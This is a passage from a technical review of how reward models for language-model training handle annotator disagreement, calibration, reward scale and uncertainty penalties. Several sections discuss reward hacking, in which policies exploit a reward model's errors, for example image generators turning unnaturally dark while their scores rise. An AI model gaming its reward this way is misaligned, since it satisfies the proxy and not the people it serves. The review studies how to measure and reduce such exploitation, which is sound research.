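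A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it fits two opposing camps badly. In the divided pair, the margin has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, including each person's inconsistency. A normal distribution with those values predicts that 61% of people prefer A, but the true figure is 55%.

### How two quality thresholds fix the scale

The solution in Fang and colleagues' paper is to add labels for single responses. Each label records whether a response's quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding normal quantiles Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

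s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2 because more people call the response bad and more call it good.

In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the model with thresholds recovered both, while a model trained only on comparisons could not. Each simulated label was a new draw from the response's true distribution, as the theory requires.

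In the experiments on real data, the labels came instead from a Skywork reward model or from two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, with thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each source gave a response one score, so the labels contain no information about how much people would disagree about it. The fitted standard deviation mainly reflects how hard that score is to predict from the text, and it needn't measure human disagreement.

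The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.584 | 60.4% | 0.663 |
| Mean and variance | 78.3% | 0.525 | 60.9% | 0.660 |
| Mean and variance, Skywork thresholds | 82.9% | 0.459 | 61.3% | 0.652 |

The improvement is large when measured against RewardBench's answer key but small when measured against PPE-P's human preferences. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so much of the gain could come from copying a stronger model's judgments. The comparison didn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels, which would have tested this.

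Adding a variance without thresholds was unreliable. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, it raised log loss on PPE-P from 0.679 to 0.768. Adding the Skywork thresholds lowered the loss to 0.676.

Fang and colleagues also used 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small Llama policy through best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. They tried values of n up to 64 and graded the chosen responses with UltraRM-13b, a separate reward model. The versions with thresholds picked better responses than all the others. Scoring responses by a low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean improved selection further. The 25% quantile, for example, is r − 0.67s, which penalizes responses with a large spread.

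The difference was clearer in training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained with the threshold versions kept a high grade throughout. The policy trained with the plain mean-and-variance model soon got worse, as happened with majority labels, so predicting a variance wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Since UltraRM-13b gives each response a single score and learned from AI judgments, these results don't show whether the policies served people with differing preferences any better.

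### Using ties and strength ratings

Zhang and colleagues fix the scale by using annotators' existing labels of how strongly they preferred a response. Their model also predicts a mean and a variance for each response, but it uses fixed cutoffs to turn the difference between two scores into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by 10 would now change the predictions, because the cutoffs don't change. The table applies this rule to the two descriptions of a 55% preference given earlier.

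| Predicted label | Near-tie (difference 0.05, spread 0.4) | Divided pair (difference 0.5, spread 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 13% | 10% |
| Tie | 79% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 8% | 9% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 31% |

Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the annotators' labels. The next table compares this method with a Bradley–Terry model and with Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss, which uses only the winner of each comparison. AUROC again measures how well a model identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed; random guessing scores 0.5.

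| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over 1-to-5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the Bradley–Terry model's, with no loss of accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the best detector of disagreement was a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings for each response. It classifies a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

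These are real improvements, but detection is still poor. An AUROC of 0.615 means the model orders a divided pair and an agreed pair wrongly 38% of the time. Each test set has 500 pairs, of which only a small share are strongly divided, so the standard error is roughly 0.04. The Bradley–Terry baseline is also easy to beat because it did worse than chance. Treating its large margins, instead of its small ones, as signs of division would already give an AUROC of 0.54 on MultiPref. The study reports no AUROC for divided pairs against ties alone, which would directly test whether the model can separate division from indifference.

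Zhang and colleagues also used the rating model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 42% of them, some responses complied and others refused, and another 16% were open to several readings. Without the corresponding figures for the rest of the benchmark, it isn't clear how much better this is than picking prompts at random. Still, it suggests that an imperfect detector could help choose which examples people should check.

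### Other reward distributions

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines normally distributed scores with the logistic curve σ. The win probability is the average of σ(Δ) over random draws of the two scores, where Δ is the margin between them. The model trains on ordinary comparisons. Because the logistic curve is fixed, rescaling all the scores changes the probabilities. But different combinations of mean and standard deviation can still give the same probability for a single pair. A margin of exactly 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55, and so does a margin with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 8.

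The method measures a response's uncertainty by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other responses. Uncertainty rose as the researchers reversed up to half of the training labels, then fell as they reversed more than half. It was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on familiar chat data. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish inconsistent labels from a lack of relevant data. It also doesn't separate disagreement from a small difference in quality, because the distributions of two nearly equal responses overlap almost completely even when they are narrow.

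*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the normal distribution with a model that assigns a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. This distribution can have two peaks, one for the people who love a response and one for those who hate it.

Training may not produce those peaks. The loss pushes the winner's ratings toward 9 and the loser's toward 1. An additional training step uses labels of good, normal or bad to concentrate each response's probability in the matching third of the scale, which works against two peaks. This step reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's ECE on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. But that ECE compares the three quality levels with an answer key, so the reduction isn't evidence that the distributions match the spread of human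 opinion.

### Why one distribution per response isn't enough

Even perfectly accurate score distributions for each response can't always show whether people are indifferent between two responses or divided over them. Suppose half the public likes response A and half dislikes it, and the same is true of response B. If the people who like A also like B, everyone is indifferent between them. If the people who like A dislike B, everyone has a strong preference, and half the public prefers each response. Each response has the same distribution of scores in both cases.

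*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes this criticism in general terms. A model that averages over annotators separately for each response can't represent that the same person judges both responses.

For normal distributions, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between people's scores for the two responses. The variance of the margin is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

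If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of their difference is 0 when the scores always rise and fall together, 2 when they are unrelated, and 4 when they always move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues included a correlation between the scores during training, which they estimated from the share of annotators who declared a tie. They left it out when they used the model because a new pair has no votes to estimate it from.

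### Ensembles that vote like the public

Another approach represents the public with several complete reward functions. Ensembles usually serve to measure a lack of training data, but here each member stands for a consistent point of view that applies to every response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the share of its members that favor A over B equals the share of people who do. The members can have different weights α, so the ensemble's prediction is

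p̂ = the total weight of the members that score A above B.

The ensemble's error is the average of (p̂ − p*)² over pairs, where p* is the true share of people who prefer A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most ε.

A small ensemble can be enough, however large the population is. If we draw k people at random and use each person's reward function as a member with weight 1/k, the expected squared error on a pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) members has a mean squared error across pairs of at most ε. An ensemble of 25 is enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), and 100 members are enough for 5 points.

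This proves that a good ensemble exists, but nobody observes the complete reward functions it would be drawn from. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even with one prompt and the exact preference share for every pair of responses.

Another theorem shows that members with extreme views can be removed with limited loss of calibration, but it is of little use at realistic error levels. On MultiPref, the majority's average share was 63%, so any single reward function disagrees with at least 37% of votes. With ε = 0.01, a function would count as extreme only if it disagreed with more than 100% of votes, which is impossible.

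The researchers build the ensemble one member at a time. They train the first reward model to match the vote shares, using squared error. They train each later model on the remaining error, then choose new weights for all the members. They tested ensembles of up to eight models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. On all four, two to four members were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that always assigns the majority's choice a probability of 1. The gains mostly leveled off at around six members.

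That benchmark is easy to beat. If a share p of annotators chose the majority's response, the single model's squared error is (1 − p)², while always predicting 0.5 gives (p − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − p. On MultiPref, where p averages 63%, a model that always predicts 0.5 would beat the benchmark by about 0.12. A comparison with the win probabilities of one Bradley–Terry model trained on the same vote shares would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

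When the ensemble's members ranked 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, their rankings were only partly correlated, and their favorite responses differed in tone and emphasis. But different rankings don't show that the members correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the public ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. People then split 50–50 on every pair. They would also do so if half ranked the responses B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. So an ensemble could match every pairwise share and still be wrong about which response people like best.

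Pairwise calibration doesn't separate the near-tie from the divided pair either. It depends only on which response each ensemble member scores higher, not by how much, so an ensemble with 55% of its weight on members that score A higher is calibrated on both pairs.

### What the data must contain

The methods differ mainly in the extra information they use to explain the votes.

| Method | Data it needs | What remains undetermined |
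|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance from comparisons | Winners of comparisons | The scale of the variances, and often their relative sizes |
| Mean and variance with thresholds | Quality labels for single responses | Whether the same people like both responses |
| Mean and variance with ties and strengths | Several graded judgments per pair | The correlation on new pairs |
| Distribution over ratings | Comparisons or ratings, ideally from several people | Whether the same people like both responses |
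| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several votes per pair | Real groups of people, first choices and strength of preference |

Recording an anonymous identifier for each annotator would fill several of these gaps, provided that each person judges many responses. HelpSteer2 already has some of this information, because each annotator rated both responses in a pair. Suppose one annotator rates responses A and B both 5, and another rates them both 1. Neither annotator prefers one response to the other. If instead one rates A 5 and B 1, and the other rates A 1 and B 5, they disagree strongly. In both cases each response gets one 5 and one 1, so a model trained on each response's ratings separately receives the same data. To distinguish the cases, the training target has to include which ratings came from the same annotator.

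## When does the size of a reward gap affect optimization?

Policy training uses a reward model's scores rather than its win probabilities, so a miscalibrated reward model doesn't necessarily produce a worse policy. Some training methods use only the order of the scores, while others also use the size of the gaps between them. For methods that use the gaps, a wrong scale matters only if the developer can't compensate for it by changing another setting.

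### Temperature and the KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy has a known formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Lambert derives it by rewriting the objective as −β times the KL divergence between the policy and this formula, plus a term that the policy can't change. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical. For two responses to one prompt, Z(x) cancels:

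π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · e^(Δ/β).

The reward margin Δ and β affect the trained policy only through their ratio, Δ/β, so dividing all rewards by a temperature T is the same as multiplying β by T. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, Δ is 2 and β is 0.5. The trained policy then favors A by e^4, or about 55 to 1. Dividing every reward by 2 lowers the odds to e^2, or about 7 to 1, and halving β brings them back to 55 to 1. If a reward model's margins are all twice as wide as they should be, a developer who tunes β by looking at the resulting policies will correct the error without knowing about it.

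Some software corrects for the scale of the rewards automatically. Lambert notes that early implementations adjusted the penalty during training to reach a target KL divergence, which cancels any change in that scale. Most implementations now keep the penalty coefficient β fixed. A developer who switches to a reward model with wider margins and keeps the old β will get a policy that moves further from the starting model, even if both reward models rank every response identically.

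At β = 1, if two responses are equally likely under the starting model, the optimal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are e^Δ, which are also the reward model's implied odds that a person prefers A. If 73% of people prefer A, a policy trained on a calibrated reward model therefore writes A 73% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the optimum as a weighted geometric average of the starting model and a distribution proportional to e^r, with weights of 1 and 1/β, so a smaller β gives the rewards more weight. At β = 0.5, the same 73% preference makes the policy write A 88% of the time. At β = 0.04, even a 55% preference gives odds of about 150 to 1, so the optimal policy almost always writes the favored response and the size of the reward gap hardly matters.

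### Methods that discard the scale

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt. An overconfident reward model therefore selects the same responses as a calibrated one with the same rankings, even if the scale error differs from prompt to prompt.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from the AI company DeepSeek, also discards much of the scale. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of its update:

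advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The table applies this to two prompts with two responses each.

| Rewards | Implied win probability | Distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 2 | −1 and +1 |

In a group of two responses, a near-tie and a clear win produce equally strong updates because, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, only the sign of the gap affects the update. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the middle response has an advantage of zero, but with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, its advantage is −0.59. Multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by the same positive number still doesn't change the advantages.

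A wrong temperature doesn't affect GRPO, even if it varies between prompts. But GRPO also discards correct margins. If a reward model gives a pair a margin of 0.1 because people are almost evenly split, GRPO pushes the policy toward the slightly more popular response as hard as if everyone preferred it. Raising β doesn't restore the difference between these cases, because β is the same for every prompt.

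Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true quality of a prompt's responses has a standard deviation of 0.1, error makes up 90% of the variance in their scores. If the true standard deviation is 2, error makes up only 2%. GRPO gives both prompts updates of similar size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

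*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division, using a Bradley–Terry-style reward and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. In mathematics, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the division made little difference. The gains are consistent with the noise explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the margins were calibrated.

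Two other studies used rewards whose size has a definite meaning. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a language model recommends items, and its reward reflects the share of people who named them. If one list in a group contains an item that one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain no named items, GRPO gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, with the Brier score or log score as the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation made both scores progressively worse but left accuracy about the same. It mainly harmed calibration, by making the forecasts too extreme. This harm was easier to see than it would be in ordinary chat training because the policy itself stated probabilities.

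The division can also change how often the final policy gives each answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a diversity bonus that should keep two answers in use. The division changed the final probabilities by up to 0.19.

Removing the division isn't always an improvement. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, 0% of the models' outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under standard GRPO. Lambert points out another drawback when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. Removing the division removes the extra weight it gives to prompts on which only a few attempts succeed, and these may be the most useful ones to learn from.

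A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts, which fixes the overall scale but keeps the gaps for near-ties smaller than those for clear wins. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* used this version successfully, although dividing by each group's own standard deviation also helped its 2-billion-parameter model. The paper treats the example of one vote in 40 as a worst case.

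### Errors that differ between prompts

In KL-penalized training without GRPO's division, β can correct a scale error shared by all prompts, but not errors that vary between prompts. In the earlier example, the reward model predicted 0.80 for both mathematics and stories, but people agreed with it 95% of the time on mathematics and 65% of the time on stories. At β = 1, a policy choosing between two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy would write the favored one 80% of the time on both topics. The table shows the results for other values of β.

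| | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated margins, β = 1 | 95% | 65% |
| Miscalibrated margins, β = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Miscalibrated margins, β = 0.47 | 95% | 95% |
| Miscalibrated margins, β = 2.2 | 65% | 65% |

No single β gives the calibrated result. The policy either learns too little from the mathematics prompts or favors one style of story too strongly. A separate temperature for each topic, fitted to human comparisons, would fix both problems.

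### Adding several reward models together

Developers often train separate reward models for different qualities and add their scores. The scale of each model then affects which response wins, even in best-of-n selection. Suppose 73% of people find A more helpful than B, and 82% find B safer than A. If each score gap equals the log-odds of the preference, A leads by about 1.0 on helpfulness and B leads by about 1.5 on safety, so B has the higher total. Doubling the helpfulness model's scores would increase A's lead to about 2.0, and A would win instead.

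| | Helpfulness margin for A | Safety margin for A | Sum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models calibrated | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Helpfulness margins twice too wide | 2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | A |

Changing β can't reverse this, because the sum has the wrong sign. Halving the weight on helpfulness would reverse it, so a developer who tunes the weights by testing the resulting policies can compensate for one scale error per reward model. Calibration makes the initial weights more meaningful because it puts both margins in the same unit, the log-odds of a human preference, but it doesn't determine how much helpfulness is worth giving up for safety.

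Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of scale but makes their zero point matter. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, partly so that the researchers don't have to match the two scales. Doubling every quality score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, but adding a constant to every quality score can reverse the order. If two responses have quality scores of 1 and 2 and diversity scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their products are 0.9 and 1.0. Adding 10 to both quality scores changes the products to 9.9 and 6.0. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine this constant, so a developer has to fix it before multiplying, for example by measuring every score relative to a reference response.

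### The log-sigmoid reward

A raw Bradley–Terry reward gives the policy as much credit for improving an excellent response as for fixing a poor one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a reward with diminishing returns. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy's probabilities to be proportional to

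π_ref(y | x) · P(good)^(1/β).

Comparing this with the formula for the optimal policy shows that the reward has to be

u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Raising r from 2 below the reference to the same level adds 1.43 to u. The next 2 units add 0.57, and the 2 after that add only 0.11.

In one of the paper's examples, two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 the raw reward makes the policy favor the better one by an extra factor of 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The smaller factor is safer because a reward model can't reliably distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one.

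The transformation also changes what a sum of rewards means. Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw margins over the references both add up to 4.39. The transformed rewards are log probabilities, so adding them amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The product is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other, which favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. The sum of the transformed rewards is the log of the probability that a response is good in both respects, if people's judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given response.

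Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt as the reference for helpfulness. They trained policies with many values of β, so a difference in scale alone can't explain the results. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the starting model than the raw reward did at every KL divergence they tested. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores, and the policies relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

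Applying the log-sigmoid curve directly to raw scores, without the reference score, made results worse than ordinary training. This is expected when each prompt's scores can have a different constant added. The sum of the two transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of the raw rewards in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. One evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller model's errors. The other was a prompted language model, and the study had no human evaluation of the policies.

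Because the log-sigmoid is nonlinear, adjusting β can no longer correct for a wrong temperature. If three responses have rewards 2 below the reference, equal to it and 2 above it, the transformed gap between the lowest and the middle response is 2.5 times the gap between the middle and the highest. If the reward model's margins are twice as large as they should be, the ratio is 4.9 instead. Adjusting β scales both gaps equally and can't change their ratio, so the developer has to fit a temperature before applying the transformation.

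### Win rates as rewards

Another way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to use the win probability itself as the reward. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, do this for image generators with a method called CaPO. The starting model generates N images for a prompt, and each image's reward is its average win probability against the others:

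R(i) = average of σ(r_i − r_j) over the other N − 1 images.

The table shows four images, first with margins of the right width and then with margins three times as wide.

| Score | Win-rate reward | Win-rate reward, margins three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The outlier at 8 no longer dominates, and every reward is between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to combine several reward models. Lee and colleagues call these rewards calibrated, but the method doesn't compare them with human judgments. The rewards are averages of the reward model's probabilities, so any overconfidence in those probabilities carries over. When the margins are very wide, the rewards depend only on each image's rank.

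The image generator SDXL had a win rate of 61.1% over the original model when trained with CaPO, compared with 58.5% when trained with DPO. The reward model used in training, MPS, also scored the results, so the gain shows better optimization of that reward but not necessarily better images.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) uses hard wins instead. It attributes reward hacking in image generators to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny score gaps between similar images into large updates. With one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. In Pref-GRPO, a judge model compares each pair of images, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This improved the overall score on the paper's own benchmark by 5.84 percentage points. However, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one, so if the judge ranks four images consistently,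 their rewards are always 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however similar the images are. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better judgments by a model that sees both images together.

The choice between raw rewards and win rates also affects which prompts the policy improves. Suppose a given amount of KL divergence could raise the win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 on one prompt, or from 0.50 to 0.60 on another. The first improvement increases raw reward by 2.31 and the second by only 0.41. The same improvements increase win rate by 0.009 and 0.10, so the two objectives favor different prompts. An overconfident reward model distorts a win-rate objective by making responses appear to have little room for improvement. If the true probability is 0.73 but the margin is three times too wide, the predicted probability is 0.95, leaving an apparent 5 percentage points to gain instead of 27.

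### Thresholds for asking a person

Developers can also use a reward model to decide when a person should check a choice between two responses. Suppose a human check has a loss of 1 and giving a user the less preferred response has a loss of 5. If the favored response has a win probability of p, the check is worthwhile when 5(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below 0.80 and the reward margin is below 1.39.

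If the margins are twice as wide as they should be, a margin of 1.39 corresponds to a true probability of only 0.67. All pairs with margins between 1.39 and 2.77 then miss a check they should get. Raising the threshold to 2.77 would correct the error, but only if the error is the same for all kinds of prompt.

A rule for declining to answer works similarly if it uses the win probability of the best available response against a standard refusal. A fixed cutoff on a single raw score doesn't work, because the constant added to a prompt's scores is arbitrary. Rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses, has the same problem if they keep the highest scores across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the five highest scores overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding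 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would change no win probability, but all four of its responses would then be selected. Keeping the best response to each prompt avoids this.

### When is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so they propose replacing Bradley–Terry training with an ordinary binary classifier. A theorem in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives this argument some support. The theorem shows that if human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training has no KL penalty, maximizing any increasing function of the win probability leads to the same best policy, which always writes a top-ranked response.

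That theorem doesn't cover a policy that has to stay near its starting model, where improving responses to one prompt can leave less room to improve responses to another. The table shows which uses only need rewards to be in the right order, and whether a developer can correct a scale error shared by all prompts without fitting a temperature.

| Use | Is the right order enough? | What corrects a shared scale error? |
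|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward model | Yes | Nothing needed |
| GRPO with two responses per prompt | Yes | Nothing needed |
| GRPO with larger groups | No | Nothing needed |
| KL-penalized training on raw rewards | No | β |
| Sum of several raw rewards | No | The weights, and β if there is a KL penalty |
| KL-penalized training on log-sigmoid or win-rate rewards | No | No other setting does so exactly |
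| Threshold on a win probability | No | The threshold |

Sun and colleagues' argument is therefore correct for the first two uses, and in the others a scale error often matters less than it seems to. But only best-of-n and GRPO, when they use a single reward model, are also unaffected by scale errors that vary between prompts.

The choice of objective may also matter less in practice than in theory. Zhang and Ranganath found that how well a training run optimized its objective predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They recommend repeating this kind of training with several random seeds, which would also help a developer tell whether correcting the reward scale made a real difference.

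## Does using reward uncertainty during optimization help?

Penalizing uncertain rewards can delay when a policy starts to exploit its reward model's errors. It is less clear whether the uncertainty estimates must be well calibrated for this to work, because few experiments separate the effect of better calibration from that of the penalty itself. Developers can subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, optimize a lower bound on the reward, drop or down-weight uncertain responses, or use the uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses people should judge.

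### From reward intervals to probability bounds

*RewardUQ*, which compares reward models without training any policies, gives each response an interval r ± k·u. Here r is the predicted score, u is its uncertainty and k is a positive number that sets the width. In an ensemble, u is the standard deviation of the members' scores. The smallest and largest plausible margins between responses A and B then bound the win probability:

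lower bound = σ(lowest score for A − highest score for B)

upper bound = σ(highest score for A − lowest score for B).

A cautious developer can train the policy on r − k·u instead of r, where r is the estimated reward and u is its uncertainty. Since r − k·u is also the lower end of the interval r ± k·u, penalizing uncertainty and optimizing a lower bound are often the same calculation. Alternatively, the developer can filter the preference pairs by dropping every pair whose probability bounds include 0.5.

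Suppose A is an ordinary response whose predicted and true rewards are both 3. B exploits an error in the reward model, so its predicted reward is 5 but its true reward is 2.5. The true probability that a person prefers B to A is 0.38.

| Intervals | A | B | Higher lower bound | Probability that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide enough | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 8 | A | 0.18 to 0.996 |
| All five times too narrow | 2.9 to 3.1 | 4.4 to 5.6 | B | 0.79 to 0.94 |
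| Too narrow only for B | 2.5 to 3.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | B | 0.73 to 0.95 |

In the second row, the penalty is too small to change which response the policy learns to write. Multiplying k by 5 would fix this, so a developer who tunes k by looking at the resulting policies can compensate for intervals that are all too narrow by the same factor. No value of k helps in the third row, because the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount. This failure is more serious, and it occurs when every member of an ensemble has learned the same mistake and agrees on B's score.

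The bounds can also be too wide. Suppose one member of an ensemble scores A and B at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 3 and 2. Intervals covering both members' scores put the probability that A wins between 0.27 and 0.95, although both members predict 0.73. The members differ only by a constant added to every score for the prompt, which doesn't affect the probabilities in a Bradley–Terry model. Computing the margin between A and B for each member, then measuring the spread of those margins, avoids this problem.

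### How large should the penalty be?

Early work on reward model ensembles treated the uncertainty penalty as a rule of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that Coste and colleagues introduced three ways to combine the members' scores in 2024: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-n selection and PPO, but noted that ensemble members can share failures. They also found that taking the lowest score can work worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

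Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the predicted distribution of a response's reward with a less favorable one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble.

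As an example, take ten reward models, of which eight give a response 4 and two give it 0. The mean is 3.2.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −3.91 |

At β = 0.2, the variance penalty pushes the reward far below the lowest score any ensemble member gave. The variance estimate is also very noisy in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% with five members.

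The formula uses the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, which the paper describes as a simplification. This simplification can give absurd results when the KL penalty is weak. Anthropic's 2022 project used a KL weight of 0.001, which would make the coefficient on the variance 500. A response whose score had a standard deviation of 0.1 would then lose 5 points of reward.

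Most developers would tune λ instead, which can hide miscalibration just as tuning k does. Hahami and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why tuned penalties work. A successful penalty is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates were calibrated. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether the derived coefficient works better than a tuned one.

### Lack of data or disagreement between people?

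Penalizing reward uncertainty is easiest to justify when the uncertainty is epistemic, because the reward model may mistakenly give unfamiliar text a high score. It is harder to justify when the uncertainty comes from people disagreeing.

Suppose 20% of people would give response X a reward of 6 and the other 80% would give it 1, while everyone would give response Y 1.5. X has the higher average, 2 compared with Y's 1.5, but a variance of 4. With λ = 0.25, X's effective reward falls to 1 and the policy learns to write Y. Each person in the minority then loses 4.5, while everyone else gains 0.5. Collecting more data wouldn't change this, because X's variance would still be 4.

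A developer might still want to penalize disagreement, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. But that decision requires weighing some people's losses against others', or one goal against another, and a developer should make it separately from decisions about missing data. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether uncertainty penalties make policies worse for people with minority preferences.

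### A penalty tested in policy training

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of an uncertainty penalty, using their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM). They divided four preference datasets in half, trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one half, and trained a separate reward model on the other half to stand in for the true reward. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. From step 100 onward, they subtracted λ times each response's uncertainty from its reward.

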